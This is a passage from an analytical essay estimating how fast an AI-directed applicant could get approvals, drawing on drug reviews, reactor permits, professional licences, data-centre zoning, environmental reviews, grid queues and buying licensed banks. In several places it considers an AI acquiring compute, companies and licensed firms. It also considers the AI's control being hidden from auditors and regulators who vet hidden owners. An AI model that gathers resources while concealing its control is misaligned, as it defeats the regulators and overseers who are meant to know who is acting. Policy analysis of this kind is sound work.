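This speed may not last. BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* relays a Reuters report from November 2026 that the agency had quietly shelved the scheme. Companies could still apply, but Reuters's anonymous sources said their applications made no progress. The FDA said work was continuing. By then, 22 drugs had received a voucher and 12 of them had been approved.

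The reviews show that a regulator can cut its own processing time from a year to a few months when it assigns enough staff to an application, though it could hardly do this for every drug at once.

#### The years before filing

The FDA approved Foundayo based on two trials in which patients took the drug for 72 weeks. That is 504 days, ten times the official length of the review, not counting the time needed to recruit patients or run the earlier, smaller trials. The FDA expects the full reports of the final trials with the application, so a company cannot file first and add them later.

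The evidence for Rasonque was patient survival, a median of 13.2 months on the drug compared with 6.7 on chemotherapy, according to BioSpace's *RevMed receives early FDA approval for ‘groundbreaking’ pancreatic cancer drug*. A trial must follow some of its patients for at least 13.2 months to establish that median. An AI could analyse the results on the day they came in, but it could not shorten the follow-up.

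Suppose a company spends six years on trials, six months writing the application and 12 months waiting for a standard review. If an AI writes the application instantly, the total falls from 7.5 years to seven. If the FDA also decides in 50 days, it falls to a little over six, nearly all of it trial time. An AI might shorten the trials by choosing better drugs, designing smaller trials or finding patients faster, but researchers would still have to follow patients for as long as it takes to answer the trial's question.

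### A reactor in Wyoming

A regulator has to be satisfied with a reactor's design before anyone can test the finished plant. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. According to Power Magazine, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the application that May and authorised the construction permit on 4 March 2026, two years after TerraPower applied.

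The NRC had planned 27 months for the review alone. American Nuclear Society's *More good news for TerraPower on Kemmerer construction permit* reports that the target date for finishing it moved from August 2026 to June 2026 and then to the end of 2025. In December 2025 the NRC (2025) announced that it had finished the safety review a month before that last date. The commissioners' shortened hearing and vote took another three months.

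The NRC attributed the faster schedule partly to frequent and productive contact with TerraPower, which suggests that an applicant who answers technical questions quickly can shorten the regulator's work as well as its own. It also credited Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The order required the NRC to adopt an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and to enforce it by capping the hourly fees it can charge applicants. Because both factors were present at the same time, the case does not show how much TerraPower's answers contributed.

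The NRC says its staff finished the technical review of TerraPower's permit application in less than 18 months. TerraPower also waited two months for the application to be accepted and three months for the hearing and vote. The order's 18-month limit starts at the first required step, so the permit would have missed it by about half a year.

The permit allows TerraPower to build the reactor but not to run it. Running it requires a separate operating licence, according to American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. The company can apply for that licence during construction, so the licence review and the building work may overlap. TerraPower also built during the permit review. It started on the non-nuclear parts of the plant in June 2024, a month after the review began, and expects to finish the plant in 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction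 permit for first Natrium plant*. Even an instant permit would therefore have brought the opening forward by less than the two years the permit took. The environmental review, which ran alongside the safety review, follows rules that also apply to many ordinary buildings.

### Doctors and lawyers

The FCA can approve a person in three weeks because the candidate has already spent years gaining the necessary experience. Professional licences explicitly require years of experience.

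A British medical degree usually takes five years, and new doctors then work under supervision for a year before full registration. Qualifying as a solicitor in England requires a degree or an equivalent qualification, two years of qualifying work experience and a pass in both stages of the Solicitors Qualifying Examination. Candidates sit the written papers at test centres on set dates. In most American states the bar examination takes place only in February and July, so somebody who is ready in March waits four months to sit it and then several weeks for the result.

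An AI system may well be able to answer the examination questions, but it cannot get a licence because the profession admits only humans, and examiners check candidates' identity in person. AI tutoring might help candidates learn faster and avoid a second attempt. It would not shorten the supervised year in a hospital, because the regulator requires the full year.

People's qualifications are therefore an exception to the order of waits from shortest to longest. The licensing body decides quickly, but preparing to qualify can take longer than getting a bank charter or a reactor permit. An AI would rarely wait for someone to qualify, because it could look for a person who qualified years ago.

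### Garfield and the Utah trial

Regulators have already approved services in which AI does much of the licensed work. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had allowed to provide legal services through AI. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from the first reminder to the small-claims court.

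The authority treated Garfield as a law firm, with the usual duties and compulsory insurance. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces. The system may not propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases. It also needs the client's approval before each step. Philip Young, the lawyer who co-founded the firm, planned to check all the system's output at first and later only a sample.

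Utah went further in January 2026, when it announced a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without a doctor deciding each case. The trial covers about 190 common medicines and excludes drugs such as painkillers with a high risk of abuse. It operates through a regulatory sandbox, as Delaware's proposed AI-run companies would.

Doctors had to review the system's first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before it could act alone, and it still passes uncertain cases to a doctor. If a doctor can check 30 renewals an hour, 250 take just over eight hours, so the length of this stage depends mainly on how soon enough patients ask for renewals. Drug trials also have to wait for evidence to accumulate, but they take far longer.

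The system has no medical licence. Doctronic is responsible for it and took out malpractice insurance that covers the system's decisions. The system only continues treatment that a licensed human clinician has already prescribed.

The founders of both services had to go through a regulator's review, but once approved, the services can handle each additional client in minutes. The English regulator approved one firm for a narrow type of claim, and Utah approved one company for a list of medicines, so neither case suggests that a general-purpose AI could obtain an unrestricted licence. Each extension to riskier work would probably need new evidence and further approval.

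### The floors compared

The floors in the last column are estimates. For British firms and managers, each floor is the time within which the fastest quarter of cases finished. Except in the two rows on qualifying, the floors assume that qualified people are available.

| Licence | Deadline or target | Time in practice | Approximate floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent of a British payment firm | 2 months | Usually the same day | Same day |
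| Controlled role in a British financial firm | 3 months | About 3 weeks | 11 days |
| New British firm, limited consumer credit | 6 or 12 months | 124 days | 3 months |
| New British firm, consumer investments | 6 or 12 months | 241 days | 6 to 7 months |
| US national bank charter | 45 or 60 days in 2018–19 | bunq withdrew after 301 days | Uncertain, and longer if the firm needs a better record |
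| New US medicine, standard review | About 12 months from submission | Usually on time | 12 months, plus years of trials |
| New US medicine, national priority voucher | 1 to 2 months | 50 days for Foundayo, by the FDA's count | 2 to 4 months, plus years of trials |
| US reactor construction permit | 18 months under the 2025 order | 2 years for TerraPower | About 18 months, plus construction and an operating licence |
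| Qualifying as a solicitor in England | None | Depends on exam dates and work experience | 2 years after a degree or equivalent |
| Qualifying as a doctor in the UK | None | Usually 6 years to full registration | About 6 years |

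## Land-use, environmental and building permits

A data centre developer has to satisfy a planning authority, environmental regulators, building inspectors and a grid operator, but doesn't need a federal licence like the one for TerraPower's reactor. An AI acquiring its own computing capacity would need the same approvals, unless it rented space in a building that already had them.

### Which stages can overlap

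A developer who wants to build a data centre on American farmland usually starts with an option on the land, a right to buy it at an agreed price if the approvals are granted. The developer then checks the zoning, the local rules on what may be built where. If the zoning doesn't allow a data centre, the developer has to request a change or a special permit. Elected officials normally vote on such requests after a public hearing.

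DeKalb County in Georgia received such a request for a million-square-foot data centre on about 95 acres, partly zoned for small residential lots. Residents' opposition forced the county's commissioners to postpone one vote in November 2025, according to CBS News' *DeKalb leaders extend data center moratorium to June*. The commissioners then extended a temporary ban on new data centres by about six months.

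Some other stages can start while the zoning decision is pending. The table shows the usual order in the United States, though the order varies by location.

| Stage | What it usually has to wait for | What can run alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning or special land-use permit | An option on the land and a site plan | Environmental studies and the grid application |
| Federal environmental review, if the project needs one | A defined project that requires a federal decision | Zoning and state permits |
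| Air and water permits | A choice of generators and cooling system | Zoning and detailed design |
| Building permit | Zoning approval and detailed drawings | The grid operator's studies |
| Grid connection | Control of a site, a deposit and the operator's studies | Everything up to switching on |
| Final inspection | Finished building work | Very little |
| Lawsuit | A final decision to challenge | Construction, unless a court stops it |

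Because several stages overlap, their lengths do not simply add up. Let *Z* be the months that zoning takes, *B* the building permit, *C* construction, *Q* the grid connection and *F* the final tests and inspections. If the developer applies for zoning and for the grid connection on the same day, the data centre opens after

T = max(Z + B + C, Q) + F

In an invented example, a data centre needs nine months for zoning, four for the building permit, 18 for construction and, alongside these stages, 48 for a grid connection. Final checks take another month. The building would be finished after 31 months but would have no power until month 48, so the data centre would open after 49 months. An AI that halved the time for zoning and the building permit would save six and a half months on those stages, but the data centre would open no sooner. The AI would bring the opening forward only if the grid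 connection took less than 31 months, or if the developer generated its own electricity.

### Building permits under the same law

English law gives a local council 8 weeks to decide a minor planning application, 13 weeks for a major one and 16 if the project needs an environmental impact assessment. But the council and the applicant can agree on a longer period, and official statistics then count a decision within that period as on time. An applicant who refuses to extend can appeal once the deadline has passed, but the appeal goes to a national inspectorate with its own queue, so most applicants have good reason to agree.

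Czech law imposes a 20-day waiting period on property transfers that applicants cannot shorten. The wait gives owners time to object if somebody has forged a sale.

Other waits can vary by location even under the same national law. When the World Bank compared cities within European countries, the written rules hardly differed, and most of the variation came from how efficiently local offices worked. None of the cities got the top score for the time it takes to get a building permit.

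Across countries, the weakest point is usually the public services that help applicants follow the rules. The World Bank's *B-READY 2025 data* covers 101 economies. On property and construction, they averaged 68 out of 100 for both their rules and efficiency in practice, but only 43 for services such as online platforms, shared databases and published timetables. Fewer than a quarter offered a single website for an entire property transfer, and fewer than a tenth let a buyer carry out all the checks on a property in one place. An AI agent can fill in an online form in seconds, but a person still has to go and check a land register that exists only on paper.

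*How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett, 2015) compared the legally required times that experts gave for *Doing Business* with the times that managers reported in the World Bank's surveys of firms. It covered construction permits, operating licences and imports. The experts' figures were a poor guide to how long firms had waited, and the reported waits varied widely even among firms in the same country under the same rules.

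Their explanation is that strict rules and weak enforcement leave room for "deals". One firm gets its permit in days because it knows the right official or pays a bribe, while another waits for months. Favouritism may not explain all of the variation, since managers may misremember how long a permit took and projects differ in size. But if the explanation is broadly right, a flawless application would help less in such a country than a well-connected human intermediary. An AI with no local contacts could still face a long wait, even if it prepared the application quickly.

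### The federal environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. It applies to a private project only if the project needs federal land, money or permission, for example to fill a wetland. Many data centres on private land can probably avoid it. According to *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), a study for the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, about 95% of US solar capacity is on private land, and most of those projects need no NEPA review.

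Environmental reviews have three levels. If a project belongs to a type that normally does little harm, the agency can apply a categorical exclusion, usually within days or weeks. If the effects are uncertain or probably minor, it writes an environmental assessment, for which the law generally allows one year. A project likely to have significant effects needs an environmental impact statement, which has a two-year limit and can be up to 150 pages long, or 300 for unusually complex projects.

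Most complaints about delay concern the environmental impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), from the White House office that oversees federal environmental reviews, reports that statements finished in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years from the official notice that a review was starting. The median was 3.6 years in 2019. Of the statements completed between 2021 and 2024, 39% took two years or less.

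A few very long cases pull up the average. Of the 1,903 statements published between 2010 and 2024, agencies completed 118 within a year, and 15 took between 13 and 14 years. A developer who plans around the median has an even chance of waiting longer and a small chance of waiting several times as long.

Only about 1% of federal reviews are of this kind, and the true share may be smaller. The law covers more than 100,000 federal actions a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). The council's 1,903 statements come to about 127 a year, or little more than one in a thousand of those actions. That count leaves out supplements and some statements by state agencies, but including them would not change the share much.

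Zapatka and Landau's data, published in September 2026, also show that long reviews are rare. Agencies applied a categorical exclusion to 91% of about 32,000 energy-related reviews. Many of these concerned research grants or office tasks, so the share is a poor guide to how quickly a power plant gets through review. Low-carbon energy projects that needed an impact statement took a median of 2.75 years to reach a decision, and the solar projects among them took 1.75 years. These medians cover roughly 2010 to 2025, so they aren't evidence that reviews have slowed since 2024.

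#### What fills the two years

Neither set of figures separates the applicant's time from the agency's. The Council on Environmental Quality did not subtract pauses, because agencies had not consistently recorded them. A project may have paused because the developer ran out of money or because the agency was waiting for another department.

Under rules that the council withdrew in 2025, an agency had to wait at least 30 days after the final statement before making its decision. The median gap was 2.8 months, nearly three times as long, so the law itself may require little of the delay.

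Some researchers argue that the review is rarely the main obstacle. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Permitting Reform and the Incidence of NEPA as a Source of “Delays”* summarises more than 40 studies and attributes delays to tight budgets, slow communication and poor coordination between authorities. In one study of the US Forest Service, the two longer types of review took about a fifth of a project's planned time. The centre campaigns for strong environmental rules, but Resources for the Future, an environmental economics research institute, also found that the law creates few hurdles for renewable energy projects, according to Inside EPA's *RFF Findings Show Minimal NEPA Delays, Urging Broader Permitting Update* (2025).

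If understaffing causes most of the delay, an applicant's AI can do little about it. Reusing earlier work looks more promising. An agency can first study a whole region or type of project, then write a shorter "tiered" statement for each site. Zapatka and Landau found that tiered statements took a median of 593 days, about 16 months less than the 1,087 days for ordinary ones. They warn that the samples are small, and the comparison excludes the time spent on the initial study.

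### What a lawsuit adds

Opponents can sue an agency once it has made its decision. They generally have six years to do so unless another law sets a shorter limit, so a developer who has every permit may still face a challenge after the building opens.

Plaintiffs have historically challenged fewer than 1% of federal actions under NEPA, but that average includes routine exclusions, and a large controversial project runs a much higher risk. If the plaintiffs win, the court usually cancels the decision, and the agency must repeat part of its review. Judges issue injunctions against construction less often, but a lawsuit can stop the work without one, because a lender may refuse to finance a project that could lose its permit.

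The Supreme Court's May 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* made such lawsuits harder to win. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The federal railway regulator had published an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line in December 2021. An appeals court overturned the approval, ruling that the regulator had not properly studied the effects of additional oil drilling in Utah and of refining the oil elsewhere.

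All eight justices who took part disagreed with the appeals court. The regulator did not have to study drilling and refining, because these were separate projects over which it had no authority. The Court also told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about the depth and breadth of its study. A court need not cancel an approval because the study has a flaw.

The ruling could shorten reviews as well as lawsuits. Agencies had been writing longer statements partly to protect themselves in court, and if judges now demand less, officials can leave out remote effects. If a data centre needs a federal permit to cross a wetland, for example, opponents would find it harder to argue that the agency should have studied a separate gas field that fuels its power supply. The ruling interprets only the federal environmental law, so it does not bind state courts applying state environmental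 laws.

Even so, the railway's promoters waited almost three and a half years from the approval to their victory. The risk of such a delay can make a hasty review a bad bargain. If a quicker review saves *S* months but raises the probability of a lawsuit by Δq, and a lawsuit costs *L* months on average, the quicker review saves time only if

S > Δq × L

Suppose it saves six months but raises the risk of a three-year lawsuit from 10% to 30%. The added expected delay is 0.2 × 36 = 7.2 months, which is more than the saving.

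Agencies with short reviews, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to be sued as others, according to R Street (2021), an American free-market think tank. But the Forest Service also makes decisions about logging on public land, which people fight over however long the review takes, so the correlation doesn't prove that short reviews caused the lawsuits.

### The wait for electricity

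For a large data centre, the grid connection may well take longer than any permit. The grid operator has to study whether its lines and substations can carry the extra power, and then someone has to build whatever is missing.

The best American figures are for power plants, which also have to queue for a grid connection. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, found in July 2026 that the median time from application to connection agreement was well over three years in 2025, and that power plants took more than five years to start operating, according to the American Public Power Association. The whole process took less than two years from 2000 to 2007, according to PV Tech's *US grid connection backlog, dominated by solar, grows to 2.6TW in 2023*.

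The wait for a grid connection has begun to fall. Power plants that started up in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, compared with 5.5 for those completed in 2025, according to *Queues Are Healing* (2026) by Interconnection.fyi, a data company that works with the laboratory. Developers who gave up also did so sooner, after 21 months instead of 35. Since 2024, federal rules have required most grid operators to study projects in groups rather than one by one, which may explain part of the improvement.

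These figures are only a rough guide to the wait for a data centre, which goes through a different process because it draws power instead of supplying it. The two queues still affect each other, because a grid operator may be unable to serve a new data centre until new power plants have connected to the grid.

Many applicants have no firm plan to build. By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75% of the generating capacity that sought a connection between 2000 and 2020, and only 13% was in operation. Something similar is happening in Texas. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that by August 2026 more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centres, had asked for a total of 474 gigawatts. That is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. The grid operator, ERCOT, later excluded 373 projects from its first group study.

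Applicants file speculative requests because a place in the queue is valuable and used to be cheap. Software that can prepare applications for hundreds of sites would make the problem worse, for the reasons given in the queueing model at the start. ERCOT tries to discourage speculative requests by requiring a deposit. Most large projects had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July 2026 to enter the first study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

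The deposit for a single 100-megawatt data centre is $5 million. An AI could register a hundred Delaware companies for $11,000, but places for a hundred such data centres would tie up $500 million, so an applicant is limited by its capital rather than by how fast it can apply.

### Political decisions in both directions

In April 2025, after President Trump declared a national energy emergency, the US Department of the Interior announced emergency procedures for mining and energy projects on federal land. It promised to complete environmental assessments within about 14 days and environmental impact statements within about 28 days. The median impact statement in 2024 took a little over two years. The department finished its assessment of a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah in 11 days. Wind and solar projects did not qualify, so the wait depended on which types of project the government favoured.

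Congress added a paid fast track for environmental reviews in July 2025. According to the *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026), a sponsor that pays 125% of the cost of a review should then receive an impact statement within a year or an assessment within 180 days. Delaware also sells faster company filings, but its clerks only have to check a form, while an environmental review may depend on biologists, other agencies and public comments.

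A deadline is also hard to enforce. In February 2024 the owner of a Montana coal mine asked a court to hold an agency to the two-year limit for its impact statement. The court found the request premature because the agency could still meet the deadline or extend it. The agency published the statement in June 2025. The Congressional Research Service concludes that, if other courts agree, a sponsor can sue only after the agency has missed its deadline.

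#### The Texas pause

A government can quickly suspend a process it has opened, as Texas did in 2026. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid. ERCOT paused its group study the same day, ten days after the deadline for the security. It also stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on.

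The auditors asked about each project's power and water use, tax breaks and effect on neighbours. They also asked for clear documentation of all ownership and controlling interests, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A developer would have trouble providing this if its chain of owners was unclear, or if it took instructions from an AI and did not want to disclose it.

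On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres until ERCOT had completed its audit. His order set no end date. Campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still being issued. The regulator suspended those permits, shut down its entire automated filing system and required paper applications for staff to review, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

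Automation had cut the wait for some of these permits to close to zero, but officials reversed that within weeks. An AI applicant that relies on automated approvals should expect to lose them when the permitting authority comes under political pressure, which is also when fast approval would be most useful to it.

Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data centre approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Ten days later his office told the regulator that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and by 16 November, eight weeks after the order, permits were being issued again. The grid pause was apparently still in place on 28 November, nearly four months after it began. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later.

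The pause did not cover the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, and it may not apply to a project that generates all its own electricity on site.

#### Local bans

Voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures about data centres on 3 November 2026 and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many apply only to data centres above a certain size, typically 25 megawatts, or only for a limited time. One in Kansas places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

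Ohio alone passed 21 measures. A group there is collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. It had about 150,000 signatures in mid-November and will probably need more than 459,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

Statewide bans have been harder to pass. Legislators in at least 11 states had proposed temporary bans by March 2026, but none had become law, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). In April the Maine legislature voted to stop permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. At least 21 Maine municipalities had similar restrictions when Common Dreams published *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026).

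The bans do not seem to have slowed the industry. US data centre capacity under construction grew by 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026), and an analyst there expected developers to move projects elsewhere. But the growth predates the November votes, and many of those projects probably got their permits before opposition grew stronger. If enough places ban data centres, permit queues will get longer in the rest.

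Where a ban is likely but not yet in force, getting approvals faster also improves a project's chance of going ahead, because state law often protects approvals that a developer already holds. The simple formula for waiting time leaves this out. If a county has a 20% chance each year of adopting a ban, a project that needs two years to get its approvals has a 64% chance (0.8²) of getting them in time. An AI that cut this to one year would raise the chance to 80%. But the threat of a ban would push every other developer to file early too, and a sudden rush of applications may persuade the county to adopt the ban.

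### xAI's turbines

Elon Musk's AI company xAI powered its first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, before it had all its permits. It ran as many as 35 gas turbines that the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, said had no permits. The company later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

xAI repeated the approach for its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, and put the turbines about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it understood the turbines to be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a trailer, so it required no air permits. Installation began on 1 August 2025, according to the NAACP's April 2026 complaint, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over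 xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026).

The number of turbines in Southaven rose from at least 27 in April 2026 to 69 by October. The NAACP says the plant could emit more than 5,000 US tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and breathing problems. In January, the federal Environmental Protection Agency had rejected the idea that such turbines were exempt from the rules because they are mobile, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

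In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the data centre served national security. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. On 30 October she also refused xAI's own request and ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's air-quality plan. She has not yet decided whether the company broke the law or whether to order the turbines to stop while the case continues.

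That ruling came 15 months after the first turbines arrived. The state had given some of them five months beyond the usual 12 because the permanent turbines, which have permits, were late (Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026)). In August xAI said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted power plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026).

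So far xAI has gained more than a year of electricity by relying on a disputed exemption instead of waiting for a permit, though it may still face penalties or a shutdown. An AI could read every state's air rules in an afternoon and find similar exemptions, and that speed would help an applicant considerably. But the exemption worked only because a regulator accepted it and xAI had the money to buy dozens of turbines and defend itself in court. A small company with the same legal theory might have lost its generators and its financing after the first legal threat.

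### What AI changes for each side

An applicant's AI can most obviously help with drafting. Since 2023, federal law has let developers write their own environmental reviews under the agency's supervision, which shifts some of the time from the agency to the applicant. An AI could produce a 300-page first draft in minutes. But the agency must still check the draft and take responsibility for it, and somebody must still collect the data in the field. If the review needs a breeding-season bird survey and the developer applies in August, the survey has to wait until spring.

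There is only weak evidence that shortening environmental impact statements shortens the wait for a permit. Zapatka and Landau found that the average length of energy-related statements fell from 317 pages to 269 after Congress imposed page limits in 2023. They did not test whether the shorter documents were quicker to produce, and some of the text may have moved to appendices, which don't count towards the limit.

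On the agencies' side, researchers on the PermitAI project at a US government laboratory in the Pacific Northwest have made more than 120,000 documents from 60,000 environmental reviews searchable. Their AI labelled details such as the type of project with at least 90% accuracy. An official could use the archive to find earlier studies of the same river or the same kind of power line. This might save months, given how much faster tiered reviews are, though making the documents searchable does not by itself shorten a review.

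In England the government has tested an AI tool called Extract, which converts old paper planning records and maps into digital data. In trials it took about three minutes per record, compared with one to two hours by hand. Extract could also help provide the online services whose absence lowers the World Bank's scores, but it doesn't bring forward the meeting at which councillors vote on an application.

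Many American grid operators are also adopting AI and other automation for their connection studies. These studies are mostly calculation, so software could shorten them more than it could shorten a public hearing, but faster studies would not reduce the time it takes to build a substation. The operators introduced other reforms at the same time, and nobody has yet separated the effect of the AI from the effects of those reforms.

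Objectors may gain the most from AI, because they start with the least help. The British service Objector sells homeowners an AI-written objection to a planning application for £45. It looks for grounds on which the council could refuse the project, ranks them by likely impact and drafts the letter. A planning consultant would charge far more. Residents who could never afford one can now make arguments that an official has to take seriously, and their objections may also reveal real problems earlier.

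The work falls on the officials who read the letters. At 15 minutes each, 200 letters take one official 50 hours, and 2,000 take 500 hours, or about three months. AI can group letters that make the same point, but it can also word each letter differently and add a new argument to it. Some of these arguments may rest on court cases that don't exist, so somebody has to check them.

American law gives objectors a further reason to raise every possible point. Courts generally expect plaintiffs to have raised their arguments with the agency during the comment period, and may refuse to hear any they left out. Objectors who use an AI to find every possible defect in a draft impact statement can therefore keep more arguments available for a lawsuit. The *Seven County* ruling makes each argument less likely to succeed in federal court, but the agency still has to deal with them before it decides.

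A developer's AI could draft replies to all 2,000 letters overnight, but whether that would win the permit depends on who decides. A grid engineer or an air-quality official may change their mind after a good technical answer. Elected commissioners in a county like DeKalb also have to consider how many of the letter-writers will vote against them.

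## Using permissions that others already hold

A developer who rents space in a finished data centre doesn't need the county commissioners' approval, because the owner got it before construction began. Newcomers can often avoid other waits in a similar way, by buying a firm that holds the right licence, paying a licence holder to act for them, or hiring a professional who qualified years ago. These arrangements are lawful and common, so a well-funded AI could act sooner than if it had to obtain each permission itself.

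### Buying a licensed firm

A financial firm normally keeps its licence when its owners sell their shares, so the regulator vets the buyer instead. In the UK, anyone who wants to control a licensed firm, through shares, votes or other significant influence, must notify the regulator beforehand. The FCA can object to the buyer or approve the purchase with conditions (*Regulating existing businesses 2025/26*). British law gives the regulator 60 working days to decide, starting from the day it acknowledges the notice (*Part XII Control Over Authorised Persons*). Taking control before approval is a criminal offence unless that period has run out (Radmore, 2022, *FCA updates on change in control delays*).

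Buyers of an existing firm wait much less time for a decision from the FCA than founders of a new one. Between January and March 2026 the FCA decided half of all change-of-control notices within 41 days and three-quarters within 65. It decided a quarter of new firms' applications within 105 days and half within 138. Some change-of-control notices came from existing shareholders who wanted a larger stake, so a buyer with no existing stake should probably expect to wait longer than 41 days.

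The FCA met its deadline for 99.9% of these notices in 2025/26, but that figure overstates its speed, because here too the deadline runs only from when a notice is complete. According to *When is a change in control application complete*, a post by the law firm Linklaters, British regulators often call a notice incomplete when they merely have further questions. The 41-day figure is more reliable, since the FCA counts from the day it receives the notice, whether or not it is complete.

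Neither figure includes the time needed to find a seller, examine its books and agree a price. The medians are 97 days apart, so buying is faster only if this work takes at most about three months longer than preparing a new licence application. Much of this work is reading and calculation, so an AI could save more time on a purchase than on an application, although the seller's owners would still take their own time to decide.

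In the United States, the Federal Reserve has 60 days from receiving a complete notice to block the purchase of a bank that it supervises. The regulation, in the eCFR's *Procedures for filing, processing, publishing, and acting on notices*, allows it to add 30 days and then two extensions of up to 45 days each, for a maximum of 180 days. If it does not act by the deadline, the buyer may go ahead. Most of the grounds for the last two extensions are faults that a careful buyer can avoid, such as missing information. But the buyer must also announce the purchase in a local newspaper, and the public normally has 20 days to comment.

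The Federal Reserve then investigates the competence, experience, integrity and finances of "each person by and for whom" the bank is being acquired. This wording covers people behind the named buyer, and hidden owners are one of the risks regulators worry about most. If an official learned that the buyer was taking instructions from an AI, the official would have to decide whose integrity to investigate.

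#### LendingClub and Varo

Two American financial technology firms became banks at about the same time by different routes. LendingClub, an online lender, bought Radius Bank, while Varo Money, which offered accounts through an app, applied for its own charter.

| | LendingClub | Varo |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Announced the purchase on 18 February 2020 | Applied in 2017 |
| End | Completed it on 1 February 2021 | Final approval in July 2020 |
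| Time | 349 days | About three and a half years |
| Cost | $185 million for an existing bank | Nearly $100 million for the process, and at least $104.4 million to hold as capital |

LendingClub's purchase of a bank took little more than a quarter of the time Varo needed, and LendingClub's chief executive called it a "superior route to a bank charter". The costs are harder to compare, because LendingClub also got a working bank with about $1.4 billion in assets. The purchase price comes from McGuireWoods' *Fintech Company Avoids Murky Regulatory Landscape* (2020), the completion date from LendingClub (2021) and Varo's costs from Banking Dive.

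Varo filed more than 5,000 pages, according to American Banker's *It's official*. An AI could have drafted those in a few days, but Varo also withdrew its application for deposit insurance in 2018 so it could improve its operations, Business Insider reports. The insurer did not approve the application until February 2020.

LendingClub still had to do some of the paperwork of a new charter. The OCC's *Conditional Approval #1258* (2020) covers applications to convert Radius into a national bank, charter an interim bank and merge the two. Afterwards the company had to complete the standard operating agreement for a new bank, which took until 2024, according to PYMNTS's *LendingClub Completes Standard Operating Agreement for New Bank*. One comparison, between LendingClub and Varo, also can't establish a general ratio. LendingClub was already a large lender with a record officials could inspect,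 and Varo was the first firm of its kind to get a national charter.

### Working through a partner bank

Varo served customers for three years before it had its own bank charter. It launched in July 2017 with accounts provided by The Bancorp Bank, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Varo Money Becomes First US Fintech to Receive a National Bank Charter* (2020). The company was founded in 2015, so launching this way took about two years, including the time to build its product. By the time Varo received its charter, people had downloaded the app more than four million times and put $405 million of savings into accounts at Bancorp, according to Banking Exchange's *Varo Money*. The long wait for the charter cost Varo money and kept it dependent on Bancorp.

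In such a partnership, the bank holds the deposits, while its partner designs the app and finds the customers. The bank remains responsible to its supervisors for the KYC checks, so it examines the partner before signing and usually reserves the right to end the contract. It also charges for its services. The time it takes to set up a partnership depends on the negotiations, and the law sets no deadline for the bank's decision.

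The arrangement becomes riskier when another firm stands between the bank and the app. Synapse, an American company that connected financial apps with banks and tracked each customer's balance, filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. Its records did not match the banks' records, tens of millions of dollars appeared to be missing, and many customers could not access their savings for months. Federal deposit insurance didn't cover the loss because it pays out only when a bank fails, and none of the partner banks had failed.

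An AI agent with an account at a financial technology firm could end up in the same position. It might have no contract with the bank that holds its money, and the bank might not know the agent exists.

### Renting computers, factories and laboratories

Renting computing power is probably the quickest way to use something that would take years to build. Anyone with a payment card can usually open a cloud account and start a machine within minutes. Large orders take longer because providers often limit how many AI chips a new customer may use and negotiate bigger contracts individually.

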